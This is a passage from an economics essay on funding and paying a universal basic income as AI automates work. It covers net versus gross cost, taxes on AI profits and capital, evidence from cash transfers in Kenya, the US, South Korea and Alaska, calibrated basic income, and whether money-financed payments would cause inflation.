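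In Sawyer's model, a UBI worth 10% of average income per adult requires taxes of about 27% of national income, even if people barely reduce their work. At 30% of average income, taxes must reach 51%. He also cites a British proposal to pay single adults £225 a week, which would need income tax rates of 65%, 85% and 95%.

### Gross cost and net cost

Tax rates like these are a bit misleading, because the people who pay them also receive the UBI. *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967–2024* (Rossbach and Widerquist, 2026) estimates how much money changes hands once each person's UBI is offset against the tax they pay for it. For a UBI just above the official poverty line, $16,000 a year per adult and $8,000 per child, the payments total $4.86 trillion, or nearly 17% of GDP, but the estimated net cost is $783.7 billion, or 2.67% of GDP.

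To get from one figure to the other, they imagine a new 50% tax on all other income, which stops at the point where it has taken back the whole payment. A household's net benefit is

$$N = U - Y \times t$$

where *U* is its basic income, *Y* is its other income and *t* is the tax rate. A parent with one child receives $24,000. If she earns $24,000, she pays $12,000 of it in the new tax and ends up $12,000 better off. At $48,000 she breaks even.

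Four single adults, each receiving $16,000, are enough to show why the two costs differ so much:

| Other income | New tax | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $16,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| $40,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$42,000** | **$22,000** |

The government sends out $64,000 and takes $42,000 back from the same people, so only $22,000 has to come from somewhere else. In the United States as a whole, the net cost is a smaller share of the total, about a sixth, because two-thirds of people live in households that would pay back everything they received. Most of the 130 million net beneficiaries would also pay for part of their own UBI.

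Using the gross cost would overstate the effect on demand about sixfold. Suppose net recipients spend 60% of what they gain, and the people who cover the $783.7 billion would have spent 20% of it. First-round spending then rises by about 1.1% of GDP. The same calculation with the gross cost gives 6.6%.

Rossbach and Widerquist also find that the net cost has fallen from 9.35% of GDP in 1967. The poverty line rises only with prices, while most incomes have grown faster, so more households now pay the whole grant back. A UBI that kept up with average incomes would not have become cheaper in this way. Raising the payment by half, to $24,000 per adult, multiplies the net cost by about two and a half, because each net recipient gains more and there are many more of them.

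The 2.67% leaves out part of the burden. The 50% tax comes on top of existing income taxes, so some people near the break-even point would keep very little of an extra dollar they earned. The calculation also taxes existing benefits such as Social Security pensions, because the census data don't separate them from other income. A retired person with $16,000 of benefits would gain only $8,000 from the UBI. Exempting those benefits would raise the cost. Rossbach and Widerquist say this is a way to estimate costs, not a practical proposal. They leave open who would pay the remaining $783.7 billion, which matters most for spending.

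### AI profits as the source

If AI's profits could cover a UBI, ordinary households might not have to pay higher taxes. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, gives a condition for this. The payment is $12,000 a year for each American adult, which has a gross cost of about 11% of GDP. The condition is

$$\frac{B}{Y} \le \Theta\,(1-c)\,R$$

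The left side is the payment as a share of GDP. On the right, *R* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of automated capital, *c* is the part of that income used up by running costs, and Θ is the public's share of the rest.

Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, close to the effective federal tax rate on corporations, and running costs at 50% to 60%. Nayebi also assumes that machines do 42% of all tasks, no new kinds of work appear, and people save 22% of output. *R* rises as AI gets more productive, and Nayebi calculates that the profits cover the UBI once AI is five to six times as productive as earlier automation. AI would reach that level around 2028 if its productivity doubled every year from 2025, or in 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

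These results can't be right, because they require automated capital to earn more than all of national income. With running costs at 50%, the public receives 14.5% of half the income from automated capital, or 7.25% of that income. For this to equal 11% of GDP, automated capital would have to earn 152% of national income. The formula lets *R* grow with AI's productivity without capping it at 100%.

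A bigger public share avoids the problem. Nayebi also considers raising the public share to a third, which lowers the threshold to about three times earlier automation. Automated capital would then need to earn 66% of national income. That is possible, but the economy would be very different from today's, with workers receiving at most about a third of all income. If running costs took half, no public share below 22% could pay for this UBI, however good AI became.

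Rossbach and Widerquist put the net cost at 2.67% of GDP. Even with the public share left at 14.5%, automated capital could cover that once it earned about 37% of national income. But this lower cost relies on a 50% tax on ordinary incomes, and Nayebi aimed to avoid new taxes.

The threshold also depends on an unusual way of modelling better AI. In Nayebi's equations, progress gives automated tasks more weight in the economy, whereas a more common approach is to let each machine produce more. Nayebi notes that under the more common approach, the boost to the owners' share would shrink towards zero, because automated work would become cheap and the tasks that still need people would limit output. AI could then make the country much richer while the AI owners' share of income fell.

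Competition between AI companies makes the UBI harder to fund, because it reduces their profits. In the model, the threshold is lower under a monopoly, and most of the increase occurs between one firm and about five. But letting a monopoly charge more in order to tax its profits is a roundabout way to help households, because they would pay for part of their UBI through the price of AI services.

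The condition also can't be used to determine whether spending would rise, because in Nayebi's model people invest everything they save and firms sell everything they make. Whether spending rises depends on what the companies would have done with the profits. If an AI company would have put 70 out of every 100 into new data centres, taxing that 100 and giving it to people who spend 60 of it reduces first-round spending by 10. If the company would have left the profits in the bank, the same tax raises spending by 60. AI profits are therefore a poor source of extra demand during a building boom and a much better one afterwards, which is also when extra demand would be needed in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

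### Which tax keeps its base

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare taxes that could pay for a UBI as AI takes over more work. Their focus is inequality. An equal payment leaves the dollar gap between any two people unchanged, so they treat the choice of tax as the main question. (The relative gap does shrink. Someone on $10,000 gains proportionally more from an extra $5,000 than someone on $100,000.)

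In one economic model, production uses human thinking, AI software and physical capital, which includes chips and robots. Software is easy to copy, so it becomes abundant, and most of the income goes to whatever remains scarce. If some essential tasks still need people, workers and the owners of hardware share the income. If AI can do everything, nearly all of it goes to the owners of hardware. In both cases, the share earned by AI software eventually falls towards zero.

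This weakens the case for the token tax that Dario Amodei has suggested. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on AI services could reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a general capital tax, because so few people own the leading AI companies. Over time, its tax base would shrink. A tax on capital, including computing hardware and robots, would keep working in both cases. Selling permits to build chips and robots would have much the same effect and would be harder for companies to avoid, because they would have to pay before building anything.

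But capital can move abroad, so these taxes would work best if countries cooperated. Land can't move, and electricity use is easy to measure, but natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. A consumption tax harms investment less than a capital tax does, and if its rate stays constant, it doesn't distort decisions to build up capital. Some economists therefore prefer it while AI is gradually replacing workers. Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a tax aimed at capital.

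A consumption tax looks like the better way to fund a basic income when the economy is short of machines, and a capital tax looks better when machines are idle for lack of customers. The consumption tax takes money that people were about to spend, so using it to fund a basic income adds little to demand. The capital tax falls mainly on wealthy owners, who spend less of each dollar, but it may also discourage them from building machines.

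The payment also has to grow with the economy. A UBI fixed at $1,000 a month would buy half as large a share of output once the economy had doubled. Growiec and colleagues suggest tying the payment to total capital income, and expect the owners of capital to lobby for tying it to something that grows more slowly.

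## What cash payments have done to spending, output and prices

The Roosevelt Institute's economists had to guess how much of a basic income each income group would spend. Evidence from cash payments in Kenya, the United States, South Korea and Alaska can replace some of that guesswork and help check premise 4, that extra spending raises output more than prices. Basic income pilots are less useful for this because nearly all of them are too small.

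### Why pilots can't measure demand

Suppose a city of a million people produces $80 billion of goods and services a year, and a pilot pays 1,000 residents $1,000 a month, or $12 million a year in total. Even if each dollar paid raised the city's output by $2, output would rise by only 0.03%, far too little to detect in local statistics.

When researchers compare people who receive cash payments with a control group, they miss any effect that the two groups share. If recipients eat out more often, for example, waiters earn more, and some of those waiters may be in the control group. The researchers would also miss a rise in rents that affected everyone.

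Recent pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid people about $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan, a reporter who followed some of the recipients, says in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) that they could afford things like a child's first birthday party at an amusement park, which "don't show up anywhere in economic data". The park records the sale, but nobody could pick it out of the region's total sales.

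Pilots also end on a known date, and the money usually comes from donors or an existing budget, so nobody in the area pays a new tax. Both are true even of OpenResearch's three-year American trial, which found that recipients worked slightly less.

To measure the effect on demand, researchers need to put enough money into one place to affect local shops' sales. A Canadian experiment in the 1970s offered payments to a whole town in Manitoba, and Chrisp cites later research which found that wages had risen for the lowest-paid workers. But with only one town, it is hard to rule out other causes for the rise.

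### The Kenyan experiment

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) covers 653 villages in western Kenya with about 300,000 residents. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each, in three instalments over eight months. In villages chosen for payments, every household with a thatched roof qualified, about a third of households there. The money equalled three-quarters of what such a household normally spent in a year.

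The economists randomly sorted clusters of neighbouring villages into two groups, then paid two-thirds of the villages in one group and one-third in the other, again chosen at random. This let them see what happened to a village when more of its neighbours received money.

In the 12 months when the most money was paid out, the payments came to about 16% of the treated areas' annual output. The same share of United States output today would be about $5 trillion.

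Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months, counting furniture, home improvements and other durable goods. Much of this spending became income for their neighbours. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have. They were earning more, mostly in wages. They had not borrowed more or run down their savings, and gifts from recipients were too small to explain the increase. Business revenue rose by 65% in villages that received payments and by 48% in villages that did not.

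Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the payments were largest. This is the most precise of the results because it is based on more than 320,000 price quotes for 70 products.

Egger and colleagues calculated the multiplier in two ways, by adding up extra spending and by adding up extra income. The results were 2.6 and 2.5, so each dollar given raised local output by about $2.50. This estimate is much less precise than the one for prices. The average of the two has a standard error of 1.39, which gives a conventional 95% range from just below zero to more than 5. The economists had few household surveys from the first months after the payments. If they leave out any effect in the first nine months, the estimates fall to 2.1 and 1.4. (One of the five economists, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.)

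### Idle grain mills

The villages produced more even though they used little extra land, total working hours barely changed, and businesses invested little. The most likely explanation is that much of their existing capacity was idle. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour. A miller, for example, has to wait for people to bring grain, so when more people can afford milling, the mill can produce more with the same machine.

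Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied this idle time in *Slack and Economic Development* by surveying Kenyan firms and observing their workers. They found the most slack in one-person businesses, which make up 90% of firms in the rural area and 76% in the towns. A tailor who opens a stall has to be there all day, even if there is only enough work for the morning. Hiring a second person doubles the stall's capacity, whereas a firm with 50 workers can add 2% by hiring one more. Small firms therefore often have more capacity than they need. When demand rises, they sell more at the same price until they are busy, and then charge more until it becomes worth hiring someone.

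Their model, based on this behaviour, gives the Kenyan payments a multiplier of 1.5 and a price rise of 1.3%, which is less output and more inflation than the experiment found. Part of the gap may arise because comparing villages can't detect price rises that reached all of them. It also can't detect income gains that reached every village. In the model, a simple comparison of paid and unpaid villages understates the programme's benefits by about 40%, and even a careful design like the one in Kenya can miss 20% of the total gain in income.

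The multiplier in the model is smaller in cities and falls as payments get larger. *Slack and Development*, a registry entry for the same research (Egger et al., 2024), reports that slack declines in the medium run after demand rises. A permanent payment could keep the miller busy, but raising it later would do less for output because the miller's idle hours would already be in use.

Rich countries have less of this kind of slack. Walker and colleagues put capacity utilisation in the United States more than 20% above that in Nigeria or Sierra Leone. Like the miller, an AI company with half its chips idle could serve new customers at little extra cost, but one whose chips were fully booked would have to raise prices or build another data centre.

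### What outside money does to the result

Donors outside the area funded the Kenyan payments, so local people did not have to pay more tax or take on debt. That helps researchers isolate the effect of receiving cash, but it means the multiplier of 2.5 does not apply to a UBI that a country funds itself.

Egger and colleagues estimate that recipients spent about 76 cents of each dollar on things produced locally. If everyone else spends at the same rate, later rounds bring the total to 0.76/(1 − 0.76), or about 3.2, which is not far from the experimental estimate. Now suppose the government had raised each dollar by taxing better-off people in the same villages, who would have spent 60 cents of it locally. The multiplier would be

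$$\frac{0.76-0.60}{1-0.76}\approx 0.67$$

Each dollar would then have raised output by 67 cents instead of $3.20.

Outside money probably also helped to keep prices down, because village shops could use it to buy more stock from the rest of Kenya. The programme was less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, so it was too small to affect the exchange rate or lead the central bank to raise interest rates. If the government had paid every poor household in Kenya with newly created money, shops in every region would have tried to restock at the same time.

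### America's pandemic payments

The United States paid most of its households at once, in three rounds. It sent up to $1,200 per adult in spring 2020, $600 the following winter and $1,400 in spring 2021, with more for children. A couple with two young children could receive $11,400 in total. The payments cost more than $800 billion, or about 3.5% of a year's GDP, and the government borrowed the money.

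Olivier Armantier and colleagues at the New York Fed asked households what they had done with the first two payments and what they planned to do with the third:

| Payment per adult | Spent | Saved | Used to repay debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| $600 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| $1,400 (planned) | 25% | 42% | 34% |

In a survey by Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber (2020), people reported spending about 40% of the first payment. Scott Baker and colleagues (2020) used bank records and found that people spent 25 to 40 cents of each dollar within weeks. People with little money in the bank spent the most, while those with large balances hardly changed their spending.

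Many restaurants and cinemas were closed in 2020, so people might have spent more of the money in an ordinary recession. What they saved could also add to demand later. Economists at the San Francisco Fed estimated that by August 2021 households had saved about $2.1 trillion more than normal, partly because of government support and partly because they spent less during the pandemic. Those extra savings were gone by early 2024. If a government sends out cash to fill an output gap, some of the spending may therefore come after the gap has closed.

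Output recovered quickly, and GDP was back at its pre-pandemic level in the first half of 2021. Unemployment fell from nearly 15% in April 2020 to under 4% by the end of 2021. Reopening and vaccines explain much of the recovery, so it is hard to say how much the payments caused. Consumer prices rose by 7% during 2021, and annual inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022.

### How much of the inflation came from government support

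Òscar Jordà and colleagues (2022) compared the United States with other rich countries that had given households less support, and estimated that fiscal support had added about 3 percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. Julian di Giovanni and colleagues (2023) used a model with supply limits in different industries. They attributed about two-thirds of the model's inflation to demand, and at least half of that share to fiscal stimulus.

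Other economists attributed more of the inflation to supply. Adam Shapiro (2022) sorted products by whether their prices and quantities had moved in the same direction. If people buy more of something even though it costs more, demand has probably risen, but if they buy less, supply has probably fallen. By this method, supply explained about half of the inflation and demand about a third, with the rest unclear. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) found that energy prices, food prices and shortages caused most of the initial surge. The tight labour market mattered less at first, but its effects lasted longer.

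Europe's experience supports the view that supply problems pushed up prices. Inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6% in October 2022, although its governments had not sent out cheques on the American scale. The comparison is imperfect because Europe depended more on Russian gas and its inflation surged later than America's.

The two causes are hard to separate, because strong demand can create a shortage. In 2021 ships queued outside the port of Los Angeles even though the port handled more containers than in any earlier year. Americans were buying far more goods than before the pandemic, partly because they were spending less on travel and eating out.

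Lawrence Summers had warned of inflation in February 2021. He pointed out that the government's proposed package would spend about $150 billion a month, while the output gap was about $50 billion a month and already shrinking. This comparison overstated the immediate danger, since households would not spend all the money straight away. But it was a better guide to what followed than the low inflation of 2020, which had reassured Scott Santens.

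None of these estimates is for the cheques alone, which made up about a sixth of roughly $5 trillion in pandemic support. The rest included unemployment benefits and aid to businesses. If the cheques caused a sixth of the 3 percentage points of inflation that Jordà estimated, they added about half a point. Their actual share could be higher or lower, because different kinds of support led to different amounts of spending.

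South Korea spent less on pandemic support, and its spending raised inflation much less. *Pandemic-Era Public Spending, Inflation, and Income Redistribution in Korea* (Ha Solleep, 2025) estimates that the fiscal expansion added 0.1 to 0.35 percentage points to inflation.

### South Korea's consumption coupons

In July 2025, South Korea began giving every resident at least 150,000 won, about $100, with more for poorer people and those outside the Seoul area. A second round in September gave 100,000 won to 90% of the population. The two rounds cost 13.5 trillion won, or $8.9 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't cash handouts estimated to have created $8.9 bil. in additional sales* (2026). The article reports 2.8 trillion won of extra sales, about $1.8 billion, although its headline gives the $8.9 billion cost as the sales figure.

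These were coupons rather than ordinary cash. People had to use them by the end of November, in their own area and mostly at small businesses. They used 99.8% of the money loaded onto credit and debit cards, but total spending may have risen by less, because someone who pays for groceries with a coupon can save the cash they would have spent.

Ha Jeongseok and colleagues (2026), in a Bank of Korea staff note, compared shops that could accept the coupons with similar shops that could not. Sales rose by 2.9% more at the shops that could. The extra sales came to 31% of the coupon money on cards, or between 16% and 40% depending on the method. Nearly all of the effect was gone two months after the first round and one month after the second.

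This comparison overstates new spending if customers moved from a large supermarket to a small grocer, and understates it if they used cash the coupons had saved them to buy something online. The note contains signs of both. After the coupons came out, sales fell at businesses too large to take part but rose in some types of business that the scheme excluded.

The economists also asked people which purchases they would have made anyway. Based on the answers, only 20% of the coupon money became new spending. The share was 25% for the poorest fifth and 17% for the richest fifth. Purchases of durable goods and leisure activities were more likely to be extra, while coupons used for necessities mostly replaced money people would have spent anyway.

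Two other estimates are higher. The Korea Development Institute found that 42.5% of the coupon money paid by card became new sales in the first six weeks. The finance ministry cited this result to defend the scheme, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Finance Ministry Rebuts Criticism of Consumption Coupon*. The newspaper also reported that a study commissioned by the interior ministry found 43%.

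The Bank of Korea economists estimated that the coupons raised GDP in 2025 by 0.12%. The coupons cost about 0.5% of GDP, so every 100 won spent on them raised output by roughly 23 won. This estimate leaves out what shopkeepers did with their extra income, so the full effect was probably larger. It is still far below the estimate for Kenya, where every 100 shillings paid out raised output by 250.

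South Korea did have spare capacity. Its economy grew by only 1.0% in 2025, about half the usual estimate of its potential growth. In the fourth quarter, when people were still using the coupons, output fell by 0.3%, mainly because construction and business investment shrank (Financial News' *Effect of 13 trillion won in consumption coupons has faded* (2026)). The coupons did little for output because they led to little extra spending and were too small to offset the slump in investment.

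Japanese estimates are similar. Yamaguchi and Kanda (2025), of the Daiwa Institute of Research, find that in most studies people spent 10% to 30% of what they received, with no clear difference between cash, tax cuts and coupons. They calculate that giving everyone 30,000 yen would cost 3.6 trillion yen and raise GDP by only 0.3 to 0.5 trillion yen.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state built from oil royalties and now invests in a wide range of assets. The dividend has usually been more than $1,000 since 1996, and the average household gets about $3,900 a year.

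Early research found that Alaskans didn't spend more when the dividend arrived, which would make sense if they had planned for it. *Revisiting the Response of Household Spending to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Kueng, 2015) traced most of that result to errors in the income that survey respondents reported. *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (Kueng, 2018) then used transaction records and found that recipients spent 25% of the dividend on services and non-durable goods within three months.

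People with high incomes spent the largest share of the money, more than 50% for those with plenty of savings. This is the opposite of the pattern in South Korea, and it casts doubt on the assumption that moving money from rich to poor always raises spending. Rich households may treat the money as a bonus because $3,900 is too little for them to plan around, but they would find the taxes for a large UBI harder to ignore.

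Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied how Alaska's dividend affected employment. Everyone in the state receives it, which left no control group there, so they compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a combination of other states weighted to match its employment before 1982. From then until 2014, Alaska's employment rate was on average 0.1 percentage points higher than the synthetic state's, which is effectively no difference. The share of the population working part-time was 1.8 points higher.

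Studies of lottery winners had suggested that employment would fall. The dividends an average household can expect over a lifetime are worth about $119,000 today, and a lottery prize of that size would lower the employment rate by about 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think that spending from the dividend creates enough local jobs to offset this. They assume that people spend half the money, that 69% of their spending stays in Alaska, and that $100,000 of spending supports 1.9 jobs. With an average dividend of $1,495, the rise in jobs per resident is

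$$0.5 \times 0.69 \times 1.9 \times \frac{1{,}495}{100{,}000}\approx 0.010$$

That adds 1.0 point to the employment rate and leaves a predicted fall of 0.7 points. The actual result was slightly better, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The pattern across industries fits Jones and Marinescu's explanation. Employment fell in industries that sell mostly outside the state, where local spending makes little difference, but held steady in those that depend on local customers. However, synthetic Alaska matched the real state poorly in these industries before 1982, so they treat this evidence as only suggestive. Alaska had also abolished its income tax in 1980, but they found no effect of that change on employment.

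As in Kenya, most of the money for Alaska's dividend comes from outside, because the fund earns its returns largely on assets elsewhere. Alaskans pay no special tax for the dividend, but they may give up state spending on things like schools or roads. Jones and Marinescu found weak signs that education spending fell.

### Comparing the cases

| | Rural Kenya | United States, 2020–21 | South Korea, 2025 | Alaska |
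|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 16% of local output in the peak year | About 3.5% of a year's GDP | About 0.5% of GDP | About 7% of the state's labour income |
| Source of the money | Foreign and other outside donors | Borrowing | Mostly borrowing | Investment fund |
| Duration | Eight months | Three payments in a year | Two payments | Permanent |
| Unused capacity | A lot | A lot at first, little by late 2021 | Some | Varied over the decades |
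| Share spent | 93% in 27 months | 25–40% fairly quickly | 20–43% | 25% in three months, excluding durables |

The shares in the last row are not directly comparable, because the studies count different purchases over different periods. Still, the cases differ in ways that matter for premises 3 and 4. In Kenya, people spent nearly everything and businesses had the spare capacity to serve them. South Korea had some spare capacity, but the payments led to little new spending. In the United States, the payments were part of a much larger stimulus that continued after supply had become tight, and prices rose sharply.

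One-off payments probably understate how much people would spend from a permanent UBI. A family can easily save most of a single $1,400 cheque, but if it saved most of the same amount every month for life, its savings would have to keep growing forever. But a permanent tax would also reduce taxpayers' spending more than a one-off tax would. The effect on demand therefore depends on how differently recipients and taxpayers adjust their spending to a lasting change in income.

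Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes (2004) found that American saving rates ranged from under 5% of income for the poorest fifth to more than 40% for the richest 5%. If people saved the same share of extra income, moving $100 a year from the richest group to the poorest would raise first-round spending by about $35, because the poorest would spend about $95 more and the richest about $60 less. If the money were not taken from other households, first-round spending would rise by about $95.

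Some cases are closer to a UBI in one respect but very different in others. In another Kenyan experiment, GiveDirectly promises every adult in 44 villages about $22 a month for 12 years, but donors pay for that too. Iran replaced subsidies on fuel and other goods with cash for all households in 2010. Chrisp considers this the closest national example to a UBI and reports that people did not work noticeably less. Inflation was extremely high, but sanctions contributed to it, and removing a fuel subsidy raises fuel prices even without cash payments.

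Alaska's dividend is the closest example of a permanent UBI in a rich, automating economy. It is universal, has lasted for decades, and comes from returns on capital rather than wages, as a dividend from a public AI fund would. But a UBI of $12,000 per adult would be about eight times Alaska's average payment. Alaska can also meet extra demand by bringing in goods from other states, and the Federal Reserve doesn't set interest rates to suit Alaska alone. The American payments of 2021 are therefore a better guide to the risk of inflation.

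A national AI fund would also differ from Alaska's in its source of income. If it owned shares in American companies, much of its dividend would otherwise have gone to other American shareholders, so the dividend would add less to national demand than Alaska's adds to demand in Alaska.

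## Matching the payment to what can be produced

A government that wants extra spending to raise output more than prices (premise 4) has to get the size of the payment right. Under the Greshm Institute's calibrated basic income, the right size would be found by trial. Elon Musk expects AI to produce so much that the size will hardly matter.

### Finding the limit by trial

The Greshm Institute is a nonprofit think tank that studies the economics of UBI. Its cofounder, Derek Van Gorder, treats UBI more as a tool for managing the economy, like interest rates, than as a safety net. Readers quote and criticise his working paper in a Hacker News discussion that Suncho started, titled *Calibrated Basic Income by Derek Van Gorder*.

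The government would start the UBI at any amount above zero and raise it gradually until inflation or financial instability appeared. Meanwhile, the central bank would raise interest rates so that banks lent less. A bank creates a new deposit whenever it makes a loan, so less lending means less new money, and the UBI would replace the money banks no longer created. Van Gorder calls the payment "funded" by this tightening of credit, and says in theory it requires no new taxes or cuts to existing programmes. If AI later raised how much the economy could produce, the government would try a higher payment.

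This rule is appealing because nobody has to forecast how much AI will add to output. Crocker, by contrast, wants economists to model each country's supply response before payments begin. Existing models may not help much, since the six that the Jain Family Institute (2021) reviewed leave out the initial effect on inflation.

Suppose the invented town already makes all it can, $100,000 of goods a week. The government starts paying each of the 100 residents $30 in new money, and they spend $2,400 of the $3,000. To prevent inflation, the central bank raises interest rates until firms cut investment by $2,400. Output stays at $100,000, but the town now makes more groceries and fewer machines.

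The Niskanen Center commentary said the Roosevelt study ignored this kind of offset, and Van Gorder includes it in the plan. But with the offset, the payment raises total output only if the economy has slack or the lost investment was wasteful.

If the investment was useful, getting more groceries now means the town can produce less later. If it takes $3 of machines and buildings to produce $1 of output a year, then after a year of investing $2,400 less each week, the town can make about 0.8% less than it otherwise could.

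A rough estimate of the highest sustainable payment in the United States is above the $10 that one commenter in the discussion asks about. Beyond replacing what wears out, American firms and households add buildings and equipment worth 4% or 5% of GDP a year. If recipients spent 80% of a UBI, and higher interest rates offset that spending only by reducing investment, a payment of around $500 a month per adult would use up all of this added investment, and the country's stock of buildings and machines would stop growing. The limit could be somewhat above $500, because higher rates would also discourage people from borrowing to buy cars, and a stronger dollar would make imports cheaper.

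Another commenter objects that young people from poor families need mortgages. At 6% interest, a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 costs about $1,800 a month. At 9% it costs $2,410, an increase of more than the $500 UBI. House prices would probably fall, but that would mostly help people who could pay in cash.

Higher rates also cost the government money. It owes investors about a year's GDP, so each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost it about 1% of GDP a year. Bondholders would spend some of that interest. Slides from a talk on UBI by Interfluidity (2015) describe the real constraint on government finance as an uncomfortable trade-off between inflation and high interest rates. Van Gorder's rule moves the economy along that trade-off but doesn't remove it.

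### Jobs that exist to provide an income

Van Gorder would worry less about the lost investment because of a related claim that today's economy has too many jobs, a condition called overemployment. Most people need a job to get an income, so when firms need fewer workers, policymakers keep credit cheap to encourage more hiring. On this view, some jobs exist because people need wages, and the economy could do without what those jobs produce. A UBI would provide the income directly, so the central bank could let credit become more expensive and let those jobs disappear.

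A delivery company might lose $2 on every order and cover its losses with cheap loans. If the loans become expensive, it closes. Its riders lose their wages, though they still have the UBI, and its customers lose a service they wouldn't have paid the full cost of. The riders' time and the company's vans can then be put to better use.

Such companies exist. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann (2018), of the Bank for International Settlements, studied listed firms in 14 rich countries. They defined "zombie" firms as older firms that persistently earn too little to cover their interest payments. The share of zombie firms rose from about 2% in the late 1980s to 12% in 2016. Banerjee and Hofmann thought low interest rates were part of the reason.

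But there is little sign that cheap credit supports a large share of jobs. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, and unemployment stayed at or below 4% until the spring of 2024. The long-run study by Jordà, Singh and Taylor is even stronger evidence against the claim. If tight credit mainly closed wasteful firms, productivity should rise afterwards, but they found that productivity fell for more than a decade.

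Van Gorder's supporters could reply that households had no UBI in those episodes, so good firms lost customers along with the bad ones. This is a fair point, and no country has tried combining a UBI with expensive credit. But expensive credit would still hurt a good firm that needed to borrow. *Universal Basic Income in an Entrepreneurial Economy* (Awal and Hashmi, 2025) models an American UBI of $10,000 a year and includes people who start businesses. In the model, higher borrowing costs reduce investment, and the overall welfare loss is equivalent to a 6.2% cut in consumption. But that UBI also requires much higher income taxes, so the result is not a direct test of Van Gorder's plan.

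### When capacity suddenly falls

Suppose a power shortage cuts the town's capacity by 5%, to $95,000 a week. Residents still try to buy $100,000 of goods, so prices start rising. If the government relies on the payment alone to reduce spending by $5,000, it has to cut the payment from $30 to $11.25. The cut is so large because the payment is only a small part of what people spend.

A government could keep the payment fixed and let inflation reduce its value. British inflation reached about 11% in October 2022, enough to cut what a fixed payment could buy by a tenth. The University of Bath's *With Soaring Prices, Is Universal Basic Income the Right Solution?* (2022) raises this problem and notes that the higher interest rates meant to control inflation also make mortgages more expensive. Raising the payment with prices would protect recipients but add to spending when there was less to buy.

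Inflation and financial instability also arrived together that autumn. After the British government's "mini-budget" of tax cuts, the Bank of England had to buy long-dated government bonds to calm the market while raising interest rates to fight inflation. Economists at the IMF, Bouis, Capelle and colleagues (2025), think central banks can sometimes handle both problems by lending to troubled institutions while keeping rates high. Van Gorder's rule would call for a lower UBI in response to either problem. That would reduce inflation, but in a financial crisis it would also leave more households unable to repay their debts.

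### When the figures arrive late

Suppose the town's government raises the weekly payment by $1 per person each month, and that excess spending takes a year to show up clearly in prices. By the time the government notices, the payment is $12 too high and spending is 3.2% above capacity. If it instead adds $1 every three months, it overshoots by only $4, and spending is about 1.1% too high. But the payment then takes seven and a half years to go from zero to $30, instead of two and a half. That would be too slow to help in a sudden wave of layoffs.

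The government also has to know why prices are rising. Tariffs and expensive energy account for part of America's current inflation of 3.7%. If applied strictly, the rule would keep the payment close to zero for now, even if workers and factories were idle.

### A cut that nobody planned for

People rely on a regular income when they sign leases and take on debts. Someone who earns $1,500 a month and receives a UBI of $1,000 would lose a quarter of their income if the government cut the UBI by 62.5%, as in the town. Someone who earns $10,000 would lose less than 6%. Cutting everyone's UBI by $625 has the same effect as a new tax of $625 per person.

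The alternative is to tax people with higher incomes, but the government then has to collect more because they spend less of each dollar. In the town, the government can take $18.75 a week from every resident to reduce spending by the required $5,000. To get the same effect from the 20 owners alone, it has to take $187.50 from each, about 9% of their profits.

If people know that the payment can fall, careful households will save more of it. The government could then make a larger payment before causing inflation, but each dollar would raise demand by less. It might be better to promise a fixed payment, small enough for the government to afford in a bad year, and vary only a top-up. This would protect households better than varying the whole payment. Interest rates and taxes could deal with short shocks, so the top-up would only have to follow lasting changes in capacity.

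### Musk's arithmetic

In his April 17, 2026 post, reported by Fox Business, Musk ruled out inflation, saying that AI and robots would raise output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) reports that he was still calling for federal cheques in September. He has also said that the government would be "basically just issuing money to people", so his claim is about new money rather than taxes.

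The claim can be tested with an old equation:

$$MV = PY$$

*M* is the stock of money and *P* is the price level. *Y* is real output, and *V* is velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar is spent on newly produced goods and services. If velocity doesn't change, prices rise when money grows faster than output.

The American money stock, counting cash and most bank deposits, is about 70% of a year's GDP. A UBI worth 10% of GDP, paid with new money, would therefore increase the money stock by 10/70, or about 14%, in a year. With real growth of 3%, inflation would be

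$$\frac{1.143}{1.03}-1\approx 11\%$$

To keep prices stable, output would have to grow by about 14% in a year. China's economy grew that fast in 2007, at the height of its boom. The Congressional Budget Office expects American growth to average 1.8% a year.

Ten percent of GDP is only about $11,000 per adult. A $50,000 cheque would be closer to what most people call a high income.

| Yearly payment per adult | Share of GDP | Money growth | Inflation with 3% real growth | Real growth needed for stable prices |
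|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,200 | 2% | 3% | about 0 | 3% |
| $11,000 | 10% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| $50,000 | 45% | 64% | 60% | 64% |

All three rows assume that banks create no additional money. In practice they do, which is why Van Gorder wants to restrict their lending.

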